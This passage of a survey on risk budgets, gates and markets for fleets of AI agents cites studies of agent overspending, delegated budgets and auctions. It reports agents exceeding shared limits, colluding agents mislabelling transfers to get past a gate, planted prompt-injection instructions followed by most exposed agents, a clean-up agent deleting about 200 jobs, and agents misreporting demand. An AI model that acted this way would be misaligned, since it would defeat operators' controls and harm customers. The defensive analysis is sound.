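The simulated agents couldn't see the fleet's total, but *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that could look it up. In one simulated workflow, five customer-service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. They had a company policy that capped the customer's total compensation and a tool for checking earlier payments. Across this and other workflows, agents repeatedly broke company-wide rules through actions that each looked reasonable on its own. Agents that can check a shared limit may still exceed it, so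 a gate still has to enforce it.

### What the shared limit blocks

The shared budget allowed all the ordinary purchases before the surge but only 14% of those during it. Much of the surge may have been sensible buying, since the agents were responding to a real change in price. Once the budget ran out, the gate also blocked ordinary purchases for the rest of the day.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried several remedies. Letting a person approve up to 50 further purchases restored 93% of the ordinary activity after the surge and added $75,000 of approved exposure. In another test, one workflow in a fleet went wrong and used up the shared budget, so a workflow that was working properly could complete only 48% of its purchases. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the operator's budget raised this to 89%.

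The study tests a shared cap with priced charges, not a market. Agents can't buy units from each other, and prices don't rise when units become scarce. In the main test, the gate serves requests in order of arrival, so a trivial purchase can take the last of the budget just before an essential one. The simulation records the charge for each purchase but not its value to the operator, so it can't show how much value this rationing wastes or how much trading would recover.

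### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits the total of the charges, so it protects only as well as those charges are set. When the researchers halved every charge, the fleet overspent in 32% of runs. This almost matches the 33% for a doubled budget, as expected, because either change allows twice as many purchases. When they quadrupled the charges, the fleet completed only 5% of its proposed spending. Complaints would quickly alert an operator to charges that were too high, but the operator might not notice charges that were too low until losses occurred.

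Mislabelled actions did more damage. When colluding agents got the gate to treat final transfers as refundable, up to $1 million passed through, and the fleet overspent in 77% of runs. The gate is supposed to prevent this by identifying actions itself, but a mistake in its list of action types would have the same effect.

The most worrying failure can happen even when nothing is mislabelled. It occurs when the price alert also makes purchases harder to reverse, perhaps because every buyer is trying to cancel at once. In the simulation, average recovery fell from 75% to 25% during the surge, so the $20,000 order lost $15,000 on average, but its charge was still $10,400. The fleet overspent in 59% of runs even though its accounts showed it within budget.

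Raising the charges during the surge works only if the gate reacts almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, the fleet still overspent in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never reacting. The budget covers only about 30 typical purchases, and the fleet proposes 25 every ten steps during the surge, so most of the budget is gone by the time a delayed gate raises its charges.

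The budget still limits the damage. If each purchase is charged at 52% of its price, a $250,000 budget allows about $480,000 of purchases, so the operator can't lose more than that even if it recovers nothing. Charging the full price would cap losses at $250,000 regardless of how much the operator recovers. But ordinary purchases alone come to roughly $400,000 a day, so the gate would have to block a large share of them. The operator has to choose between blocking ordinary purchases every day and risking a larger loss on a rare bad day.

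### Are common triggers real?

The simulation assumes that agents respond to the same event in the same way. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In 165 customer-service tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, the task largely determined which external actions they took, such as refunds or deletions. This is weak evidence by itself, since agents that receive the same refund request ought to behave alike.

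The other benchmark, AgentDojo, gives a better test because agents working on different tasks encounter the same planted instruction. The researchers examined 35 instructions, each with at least 20 runs. On average, 84% of the agents exposed to an instruction took the same external action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. These results show that giving agents different tasks offers little protection when a fleet encounters an attack, but they don't show how often a real fleet would encounter one, because AgentDojo plants the attacks deliberately.

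Shared triggers also occur without an attacker. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026) described an agent at the AI company Anthropic that investigates failed software tests. One infrastructure fault made dozens of jobs fail, and the agent opened a separate investigation for each. Every investigation looked reasonable on its own. The mistake did little harm, but an agent that restarted a server after each failure could have caused real trouble.

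An obvious defence is to build the fleet from several companies' models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that this may not help much. They asked seven models to trade in 64 market situations and removed the part of each decision that simply responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was more similar between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. If σ² is the variance of that remaining part and ρ is the average correlation between agents, then the variance of the average of *N* agents is

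(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In this experiment, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added, so adding models could remove only about half of it.

Acting alike isn't always harmful. In simulated markets where the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the true value. But when every agent read commentary falsely claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it seemed, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. These results come from a simplified market with one asset, and the result about capability is based on only 21 pairs of models.

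*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a larger comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance on questions with few possible answers, but it's still a reason not to count a second model's approval as an independent check.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out what a common trigger does to the worst losses. The two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, assume that each agent has some independent losses, averaging μ, and that a common trigger with probability *p* costs every agent a further *M*. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent at level τ approaches

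Mp / (1 − τ) + μ

as long as *p* is no more than 1 − τ. Suppose μ is $100, and a trigger with a 1% chance costs each agent $10,000. The average loss is $200 per agent, but the average over the worst 5% of days is $2,100, however many agents there are. Without the trigger, the bad and good luck of a large fleet would cancel out, and even the worst days would cost only about $100 per agent.

Problems can also spread from one agent to another, for instance when a hijacked agent writes a message that others read. Let β be the number of agents that a compromised agent will compromise on average. In a large, randomly connected fleet, an outbreak stays small if β is below 1. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the fleet, where

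S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 1.4, *S* is 51%. Dividing the fleet into ten groups that can't communicate would limit an outbreak to one group, or about 5% of the fleet, unless an attacker started outbreaks in several groups at once. Each group could have its own account with a limit below the operator's total, so that an outbreak in one group can't use up the budget of the rest.

### Passing a budget down

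Agents increasingly divide a job by creating other agents, and those may create more. If each new agent came with a fresh budget, an agent could escape any limit by creating helpers. The usual solution is to subtract whatever budget a parent gives its child from the parent's own.

Ye and Tan (2026) apply this rule to computing costs in *Agent Contracts*. They cite a team whose agents spent eleven days stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. In their own test, a coordinator divided its budget among three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up a topic. The allocations stayed within the total in all 50 trials. However, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used 56,000 before the system stopped it, because the number of tokens a model call uses is known only after the call ends. Risk charges avoid this problem because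 the gate sets the charge before the action runs.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a tree of agents of any depth stays within the first agent's budget if each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children is no more than its own budget. The proof works from the bottom of the tree to the top. An agent without children stays within its budget, and if every child's branch stays within the child's budget, then the parent's whole branch stays within the parent's. For example, an agent with 10 units could use 2 itself and give its children 5 and 3, and no number of grandchildren could take the total above 10.

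A fleet can exceed its budget even if no agent's authority grows. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes six ceilings that can only shrink as authority passes from agent to agent, including ceilings on total damage and on irreversible actions, and proves that no agent can do more damage than the agent that created it. But a parent with 10 units left could give three children a ceiling of 10 each, and every child would satisfy that condition even though together they could use 30. To prevent this, the system also needs a shared account or shares that don't overlap.

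Software bugs can break even a correct rule. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overspending, 11 of which involved several agents drawing on one budget at the same time. Chen's gate avoids this by deducting each charge before it allows the action. In Khan's tests, a shared counter without such a safeguard overspent in all 30 runs, while one that let only one agent update it at a time never overspent. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, once accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 units could "give" a child −5 and end up with 15. Its developers have since fixed this bug.

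Refunds are harder to get right. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that lends each child part of its parent's budget and returns it when the child finishes. That works if the system has an accurate record of what the child did. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how it can fail when a message gets lost. Suppose an operator allows two payments and gives agents A and B an allowance of one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the system treats A as crashed and refunds its allowance. B receives that allowance and makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the fleet has made three payments on a budget of two.

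Zhu and Wang's remedy is to count an uncertain action against the budget until the receiving system confirms whether it happened. If nobody can find out, the unit is permanently lost. They also show that agents cut off from the central account can safely spend only units they already hold exclusively. An operator therefore has to choose how much of the budget to hand out in advance. Agents with their own units can keep working through a network failure, but a busy agent can't use units held by an idle one.

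All these schemes rely on the gate correctly identifying which agent is acting. Malhotra described a clean-up agent whose filter failed, so it selected every running job instead of the few it meant to remove. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting around 20 engineers. Another team then capped deletions per hour, with separate caps for each type of resource and each area of the system. A human can override the cap, but not from within an agent's session. Trusted software labels each agent's work, and any job the agent starts inherits the label. If agents could choose their own labels, an agent that had used up its budget could get a new budget by changing its label.

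### Charging for authority instead of creation

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, argues that an agent should draw on the risk budget only when a helper it creates receives authority to do something harmful. Wang calls this Progressive Risk Vesting. New agents start in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they can't cause the harm in question. For example, a coding agent might create a dozen helpers that each write and test a repair on a disposable copy of the software. The helpers use computing power but none of the risk budget. The gate deducts from the budget only for the repair that the agent chooses to deploy.

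Wang's budget is a probability rather than a sum of money. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance that a job causes any catastrophe, which the operator has to define. Let Hᵢ be the event that the *i*th authorised action causes one. Before approving that action, the gate sets a charge aᵢ that satisfies

Pr(Hᵢ given everything known so far) ≤ aᵢ

It refuses any action that would take total charges above δ. The proof that this keeps the whole job within δ has four steps:

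1. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of the first *n* actions causes a catastrophe is no more than the sum of their separate chances.
2. The chance for each action is an average over all the histories that could lead up to it. In every one of those histories, the chance is at most the charge, so the average chance is at most the average charge.
3. The sum of the chances is therefore at most the average of the total charges. The gate never lets that total exceed δ, so its average can't exceed δ either.
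4. This is true for any *n*, so it also holds if the agents never stop acting.

The actions don't need to be independent, and nobody has to know in advance how many agents there will be. Agents can change their plans in response to what they learn. The gate has to charge for every retry, because a failed attempt may already have done harm.

The difficult condition is that each charge must account for everything known so far, including why the agent chose that action. Suppose half of all proposed deployments are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A charge of 1% per deployment is right on average. But if agents handle the harmless cases in the sandbox and request authority only for the risky ones, every request carries a 2% risk. With a budget of 5%, the gate would approve five of them, and the true chance of a catastrophe would be nearly 10%.

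Triggers shared by many agents create the same problem. A single request to email a file might warrant a low charge, but 40 agents asking to email files to the same address within a minute suggests a planted instruction. A charge based on past requests would not reflect this. Wang's guarantee requires the gate to account for such information but doesn't explain how to calculate the charge. Neither the guarantee nor Ono and Williams's limit for vehicles accounts for how many failures happen at once.

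### What delayed charging gains

Wang proves that delayed charging never does worse than charging at creation if the charges, the computing limits and the gate's decisions stay the same. The agents that receive authority are a subset of those created, so any plan that fits the budget when the operator is charged for every agent still fits when it is charged only for those that receive authority.

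To estimate the gain, Wang simulated an agent that creates several candidate solutions, scores them imperfectly and implements the one with the highest score. With a risk budget of 5%, charging 1% for each candidate at creation limited the agent to five. Delayed charging removed that limit, and the best number was 14 after accounting for computing costs. The average result rose from 0.697 to 0.737, on a scale where a perfect solution scores 1 before computing costs.

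This test is entirely synthetic, and the gain of about 6% depends on a harsh rule for the alternative, under which an agent charged at creation got nothing back for the candidates it discarded. With refunds, it could keep the best of its first five, discard the other four and try four more, which would remove most of the difference. The stronger argument for delayed charging is that, provided the sandbox works, it avoids the need for refunds and so for establishing that a discarded agent did nothing harmful before returning its budget.

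### One authorised descendant per agent

Wang also models what happens when agents pass on authority without a fixed limit. Suppose each agent with authority creates *m* helpers on average, and each helper has a probability *s* of receiving authority too. The average number of authorised helpers per agent is then

R = m × s

An agent that creates three helpers and authorises a fifth of them has an R of 0.6. Every authorised agent also has a small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. If *h* is the probability that the whole family of agents does no harm, and the number of helpers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, then

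h = (1 − p) × e^(−R(1 − h))

The first factor is the chance that the original agent does no harm, and the second is the chance that none of its helpers' branches does. With *p* at 0.5%, Wang calculates these risks:

| Authorised helpers per agent (R) | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% |
| 1 | 9.68% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% |

When R is below 1, authority eventually dies out. At R = 0.6, an original agent leads to an average of 2.5 authorised agents, including itself, so the total risk is about 2.5 times *p*. When R is above 1, the number of authorised agents may grow without end, in which case some agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. Cutting *p* from 0.5% to 0.001% makes each agent 500 times safer, but at R = 1.4 it reduces the total risk only from 51.86% to 51.10%. At R = 0.6, the same cut reduces the total risk from 1.23% to 0.0025%.

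The 51.10% is also the share of the fleet an outbreak could reach in Nagaraj and Lee's model at β = 1.4. The two models use the same equation because inherited authority and a spreading attack grow in the same way. In both, reducing the number of agents to which each agent passes authority or an attack can matter more than making individual agents more reliable.

Real jobs end, so no family of agents grows forever, and the sharp threshold at R = 1 is only a guide. The model also assumes that agents fail independently. If they all share a defect that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk can't fall below 1%, even when R is small. The calculations still help the operator decide how freely agents should pass on authority. To enforce a limit, the operator needs the budget, which applies at any value of R and stops the growth when it runs out.

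### A price for passing on authority

An agent with authority uses some of the risk budget itself, and so may its descendants. Wang derives a shadow price that takes both into account. In the best plan, the value *V* of authorising an agent is

V = w − λr − νc + ΣMⱼVⱼ

where *w* is the value of the agent's own work, *r* is its risk charge and *c* is its computing cost. The prices of risk and computing are λ and ν. Mⱼ is the number of agents of type *j* that it will authorise on average, and Vⱼ is the value of each one after its own costs. An option that the best plan leaves out can't be worth more than the one it uses.

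Suppose a deployment agent does work worth $800, uses $100 of computing and carries a 0.5% risk, priced at $1,000 per percentage point. Its own work is worth $200 after costs. Suppose it also authorises another agent of the same type half the time. If V is the value of authorising an agent, including any later agents that result, then V = 200 + 0.5V, so V is $400. If risk were priced at $1,500 per percentage point, the agent's own work would be worth −$50 after costs, and the operator shouldn't authorise it.

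The price can also determine how many helpers an agent should authorise. Suppose the first helper adds $3,000 of value per percentage point of risk, the second adds $1,400 and the third adds $600, net of computing costs and including the value of their descendants. At a price of $1,000 per point, the agent should authorise two, because the third adds less than that. This rule works only if each extra helper adds less value per unit of risk than the one before.

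The theorem assumes that authority dies out on average, and that the planner knows what each type of agent is worth and how many others it will authorise. It limits the *average* total charge over many jobs, so a single job could use several times its share, and the gate would still have to enforce a limit on each job. Wang's numerical studies cover the threshold and delayed charging but not these prices, so whether the prices would improve real agents' choices remains untested.

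## Could agents buy risk allowances from one another?

Agents could trade risk allowances through the gate that already records their charges. The idea has precedents in BP's trading of emission allowances and in the simulated market where employees bought risk tokens. Google now runs a much larger internal market, but for computer chips rather than risk. A market is most useful when agents know things about their work that the operator doesn't. An operator that already knows what each task is worth can usually calculate how to divide the budget.

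### From allocation to settlement

Each day, the operator would issue a fixed number of allowances, either handing them out or auctioning them. Agents would then trade them, with the gate either matching buyers to sellers or posting one price for everyone. Unused allowances would expire at midnight so that agents couldn't save a month's worth for one outage. Before carrying out an agent's action, the gate would cancel enough of that agent's allowances to cover the charge.

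A unit has to represent the same amount of risk whoever holds it. If a careless agent is twice as likely as a careful one to delete the wrong file, the careless agent should need twice as many units for each deletion. Otherwise, every sale from the careful agent to the careless one would increase the fleet's risk.

Settlement is harder if the operator also rewards agents for good results, because an agent's own report may be the main evidence of success. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that a report may influence the operator's decisions but shouldn't influence the verdict that determines the agent's own pay. If pay can vary by at most *L* and the report can shift the verdict's probabilities by at most ε, the advantage of honest reporting shrinks by at most 2*L*ε. For example, with a reward of up to $1,000 and an ε of 5%, lying could pay off whenever honesty would otherwise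 have earned less than $100 extra.

### Google's market for chips

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google allocates several hundred thousand chips for training AI models. Each team receives a steady income of credits. An automated bidder spends them on the jobs in the team's queue, and the market sets new prices about once a minute. Every five minutes, the system charges teams for the chips they actually used. To keep prices steady, the system limits each team's bid to an amount the team could keep paying for two hours.

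Of two pools of similar size, the one that used a market had an average of 93% of its chips in use, and the one that used fixed allocations had 75%. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so other differences between the pools may explain part of the gap. High use is also a less convincing measure of success for risk allowances, because leaving some of an allowance unused may prevent harm, while leaving a chip idle wastes money.

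### Dollars and credits

If the agents belong to different companies, they would probably trade allowances for real money. The companies would also have to agree who pays if the buyer's action causes harm. Agents within one organisation can use an artificial currency. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a currency that has no value to its holders outside the market. Google combines the two, with business units paying real dollars for their share of purchasing power and their teams spending credits.

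An agent that has no other use for its credits has no reason to save them. In the earlier example, agents A, B and C had marginal values of 10 − r, 8 − r and 3 − r and shared a budget of 8 units. When they paid 5 per unit in money they cared about, A took 5 units, B took 3 and C took none, for a total value of 57. If each agent instead gets 40 credits that expire at the end of the day, all three spend everything, the price is 15 credits per unit, and each agent gets 2.67 units. The total value is then 45.3, the same as with equal quotas and no market.

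The operator could avoid this by letting agents save their credits, or by designing them to treat each credit they spend as a loss.

### Why an agent would understate its demand

Even with real money, an agent can gain by lying about how much risk it wants. At the uniform price of 5, A pays 25 for risk worth 37.5 to it, a net gain of 12.5. Suppose A instead claims that its marginal value starts at 6.67, when it really starts at 10. The price falls to 3.33, and A gets only 3.33 units of risk, but its net gain rises to 16.7. B gets the rest, and the total value falls from 57 to 54.2.

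A profits from lying because its own demand moves the price. In a fleet of a thousand small agents, one agent's report would barely change the price, so it would gain very little by lying. The problem is more serious when a few agents account for most of the demand.

### Paying for what others lose

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the motive to lie. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each agent reports how much it values each amount of risk it might take, and the gate chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. It then charges each agent for the value the others lose because that agent takes part.

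Without A, the gate would give B 6.5 units and C 1.5, worth a combined 34.25 to them. With A present, B gets 3 units worth 19.5 and C gets nothing. A therefore pays the difference, 14.75.

| Agent | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | VCG payment | Payment at a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34.25 | 19.5 | 14.75 | 25 |
| B | 48.25 | 37.5 | 10.75 | 15 |
| C | 57 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

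After paying, A is left with

A's value + the others' value − 34.25

A can't change the 34.25, because it depends only on what B and C report. So A does best when the total value is as high as possible, and an honest report lets the gate find the allocation that achieves this. A is left with 22.75 if it reports honestly, compared with about 20 if it repeats its earlier lie.

VCG requires more work from agents and the gate than a single price does. Each agent must report a schedule of values instead of one quantity, and the gate must solve the allocation problem again with each agent left out in turn. Solving it again is easy with smooth curves but can be slow with thousands of all-or-nothing actions. Agents also pay different amounts per unit, 2.95 for A and 3.58 for B. Sivan and colleagues considered VCG for Google's market and noted that users would find these prices harder to understand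 than a single price. The proof for VCG assumes that agents act separately and that each has only one identity.

Agents must pay with something they want to keep. If its credits were worthless, an agent would exaggerate its demand under VCG as readily as under any other rule.

### Trading allowances that agents already own

In the example, the operator owns all the risk at the start and collects 25.5 from the agents. If it refunded this money based on what each agent reported, the agents would have a new reason to lie. Inside one organisation, the surplus is just a bookkeeping entry.

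VCG runs a deficit when agents own allowances and sell them to each other. Suppose an allowance is worth 3 to its owner and 7 to a buyer. The buyer pays 3, what the allowance is worth to the owner, and the owner receives 7, what it is worth to the buyer, so someone else has to supply the other 4.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better rules can't generally solve this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when either might value it more. If both take part willingly and act in their own interest, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. The operator could provide the subsidy by creating credits, but doing so repeatedly would reduce what each credit can buy.

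*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports this deficit in markets where an agent buys a partly finished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. In one test, where finishing a task earned $1, the platform had to add up to $0.88 at a single sale.

The operator can avoid the conflict through the starting allocation. If it auctions the allowances, no agent has to be persuaded to sell. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient trade without a subsidy is also possible when the parties start with similar enough shares of the same asset. Giving all the allowances to one department and expecting it to sell them is probably the worst choice.

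### Credits that are worth saving

An artificial currency can have value when auctions are repeated, because an agent can save a credit today and use it to buy access tomorrow. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for converting a one-off auction that uses money into a repeated auction that uses credits. Each agent starts with credits in proportion to the number of rounds. After each round, the mechanism deducts the payment that the original auction would charge. It ignores an agent's bids once the agent's balance might not cover the next payment.

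Karma schemes also compensate agents for giving way. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a version in which no agent can bid more karma than it holds, and all winners pay the lowest winning bid. Suppose the gate can approve two risky actions an hour and four agents bid 9, 7, 4 and 2. The first two win and pay 7 each. If the gate shares the 14 units equally among all four, the agents that gave way each gain 3.5 and have a better chance next time. This keeps total karma constant, which *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) considers essential for a scheme with no end date.

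*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) models a large population in which random pairs repeatedly compete for one resource. In numerical tests with similar agents, karma could produce an allocation that was efficient and fair over time, provided the agents cared about the future. The paper cites one comparable system in everyday use, in which American food banks bid for donated food with "shares". That system made donations flow far more freely.

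Many AI agents exist for only one task, so they have no reason to save credits. Karma would therefore work better if the account belonged to a team or a long-running workflow, which could restrain its agents today to have more credits next week.

Flexible prices have the clearest advantage over taking turns when agents' needs vary. Suppose two agents share 2 units of risk a day. Each unit is worth $1,000 to the first agent today and $10 tomorrow, and the values are reversed for the second. Splitting the units equally each day gives each agent one unit worth $1,000 and one worth $10, or $1,010 in total. In a market, each agent can spend its credits on the day when it values the units more and gain $2,000. Sivan and colleagues use a similar example to show why credits that always buy the same amount can waste resources. Their proof that a market does better assumes that agents can predict their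 needs and future prices, and that no agent is large enough to move the price.

In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study rules under which agents who lend resources early have priority in getting them back later. They prove that such a rule can be efficient or can remove the motive to misreport demand, but can't do both if it treats all agents alike.

### Thin markets and saved credits

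A market with few traders produces unreliable prices. Google considered running a separate market in each location, but prices would have been volatile, and smaller locations had about 3% poorer occupancy, so it merged them into one global market for each type of chip. As a result, in roughly 10% of cases, a team has enough quota but faces competition for chips in the location where it needs them. An operator that merged markets for refunds and deletions would similarly attract more traders, but it would be treating different harms as interchangeable.

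Gemp and colleagues' market collapsed when there was only one buyer. The buyer offered almost nothing, so the agents that had done earlier work couldn't cover their costs and dropped out. Two competitors at each step were enough to prevent the collapse with some bidding methods, and four were enough with all of them. Risk allowances cost nothing to produce, so a lone buyer wouldn't stop the supply, but it could get them for almost nothing. A minimum price equal to the expected harm would prevent that.

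Hoarding is less dangerous if credits carry over but allowances expire. An agent that saves ten days of credits can then buy a large share of one day's risk, but it can't raise the fleet's total risk. Google also limits each team's bids to a multiple of its income, which stops a team from spending a large amount of savings at once.

Letting allowances expire also has a drawback, because agents can't save them for periods of high demand. This caused a shortage in southern California's market for nitrogen oxide permits during the electricity crisis of 2000. Permits were valid for only a year, so companies had none saved when power plants ran harder. Prices rose roughly tenfold, and regulators temporarily removed the large power plants from the market. A small reserve held by the operator would give a fleet some flexibility without letting agents build up allowances of their own.

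### When trading concentrates harm

A cap limits total harm but doesn't control where it happens. In the 1990s, a Los Angeles programme let companies avoid cutting their own pollution if they paid to scrap old cars. In 1999, Richard Drury and colleagues described how oil companies used these credits to keep releasing toxic fumes at marine terminals. The fumes affected the neighbourhoods beside the terminals, while the cars' pollution had been spread across the region.

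Evidence from larger markets is mixed. Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur found in 2012 that the nitrogen oxide market cut emissions at participating plants by about 20% relative to similar plants outside it, with no significant difference between richer and poorer neighbourhoods. In California's carbon market, Lara Cushing and colleagues reported in 2018 that just over half of the regulated sites emitted more within the state after trading began, but their comparison couldn't separate the effect of trading from that of economic growth. Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng later tried to isolate the market's effect and found that it narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and others.

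Trading therefore doesn't always concentrate harm, but an operator has reason to check. Suppose A and B both work on the same customer database and C works elsewhere. At a price of 5, A and B buy all 8 units, so the whole day's risk falls on one group of customers. The operator could limit the database to 6 units. The price of each unit would then be 1 for the shared budget, plus 5 if the agent uses it on the database. A would take 4 units, B 2 and C 2, and the total value would fall from 57 to 50. The limit is worthwhile if spreading the risk reduces harm by more than the 7 in lost value. Each such limit also splits the market into smaller ones with fewer traders.

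### How language models trade

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with AI agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own value for a single item. They traded for five rounds in a double auction, where both sides post offers. In theory, each round should produce six trades at about $2.00. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with each of three models.

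| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved, by round | Price spread in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| Smith's human traders | Not reported | 3.5% |

The price spread measures how far prices typically were from $2.00. Prices moved steadily towards $2.00 only in the GPT-5.4-mini markets. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of turns before agreeing. Haggling like this would be a poor way to allocate risk during an outage.

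Simpler auction formats help models bid more accurately. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in auctions where the highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy, but the models bid too low, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 on items worth up to $49. Many planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bid. When the researchers instead raised the price step by step and asked each model whether to stay in, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20. Explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, also reduced errors. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so these changes had little left to improve.

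The choice of model can matter as much as the rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran 30 auctions with each of two small Llama models. The right bidder won every auction, but the winning bid was truthful in one auction with the first model and in all 30 with the second.

Central rules also worked better than open negotiation in matching markets, where agents pair up without using prices. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reports 100 trials per setting of markets with five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies. A matching is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A standard procedure called deferred acceptance produced stable matchings in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Negotiation between randomly assigned pairs never did so in more than 60% of trials, although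 negotiation in which agents chose whom to approach sometimes did so in almost all of them.

The agents ranked their options honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people in comparable settings. Under a different procedure that rewards lying, the agents often lied and usually benefited. An operator therefore shouldn't expect agents to stay honest when the rules reward lying.

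Gemp and colleagues got better results by training separate bidding software for each agent instead of asking the language model to name a price. In a simulated research task, the market succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a central controller using the same model. A controller with a larger model reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost. The market's advantage depended on the bidding method, since it succeeded only 40% of the time with another method. On a separate question-answering test, the market and the controller with the same model scored about the same, at 85.0% and 84.8%. In all these experiments, agents traded goods, partners or tasks, so the results don't show how agents would bid for permission to do something dangerous.

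### Virtual agent economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for agent markets in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect agents acting for different people to trade on a vast scale, and want to design those markets before they emerge by accident. They suggest that a separate currency could partly insulate the human economy from trouble among agents, and that agents might exchange it for a budget of real-world actions. They also argue that combining so many people's preferences could easily overwhelm any central planner.

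One way to make markets in risk allowances fair is to use an auction proposed by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same amount of currency. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own, because with equal budgets they could have bought the same things. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves a version of this for markets in which agents buy chances of receiving an item.

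Equal budgets make less sense inside one company. Deng and colleagues treat unequal budgets as the way an organisation expresses its priorities. But a budget set last month may not match today's needs. An agent with 300 credits and work worth $500 can outbid one with 100 credits and work worth $1,000, and nobody could spot the mistake from the price alone.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a crash in trading among agents could spread to the human economy. Fast automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed. They add that more capable agents may bid better, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, and that people without agents might have no say.

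*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes markets without building one, as Gemp and colleagues point out. Their own later experiments show that a market can coordinate agents when there is enough competition. However, later experiments by Struski and colleagues cast doubt on whether useful prices will emerge naturally from agents' bids, and suggest that markets for AI agents may need different rules from markets for people.

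### When the operator already knows the values

A central allocator that knew what the work of A, B and C was worth could cap them at 5, 3 and 0 units, with no payments and no opportunity to lie. It could also handle cases where a single price fails, such as all-or-nothing actions.

Deng and colleagues argue for a market instead of a simpler central rule that gives each team a share of every resource in proportion to its priority. That rule wastes whatever a team can't use, and someone must recalculate the shares whenever supply or demand changes. These are good objections to fixed shares, but software given each task's value can recalculate the whole allocation every minute.

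Google's market is already close to this. Most teams rely on default settings, and one central program calculates their bids and clears the market. It gets its local knowledge mainly from the order in which people place their jobs in the queue. An operator could run a risk budget the same way, with people setting the value of each type of task and the gate placing the bids.

Information that appears during the work is a harder case, such as when a coding agent discovers that a routine repair will prevent an outage. The operator could let the agent report the new value, then check a sample of such reports afterwards. Agents in the same fleet don't need to compete for profit, and rewarding them for profit would give them a reason to lie, which VCG is designed to remove. The case for trading is much stronger between agents from different companies, because they already have competing interests.

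## Do AI agents economise when dangerous actions cost more?

A gate can keep a fleet of agents within its risk budget even if the agents ignore costs. Prices are also meant to lead agents to choose the safer of two methods before the gate refuses anything, which works only if the agents try to avoid higher costs. Current agents seem to do this slightly. When researchers showed agents the cost of each tool, most delayed using powerful tools, but many still used them eventually. A plain instruction to prefer weaker tools had a larger effect.

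An operator has three ways to make an agent take the cost of dangerous actions into account. The simplest is to show the agent what each action costs. This should help if the agent already prefers to use little authority but can't tell which tools are powerful. If it has no such preference, its behaviour should not change.

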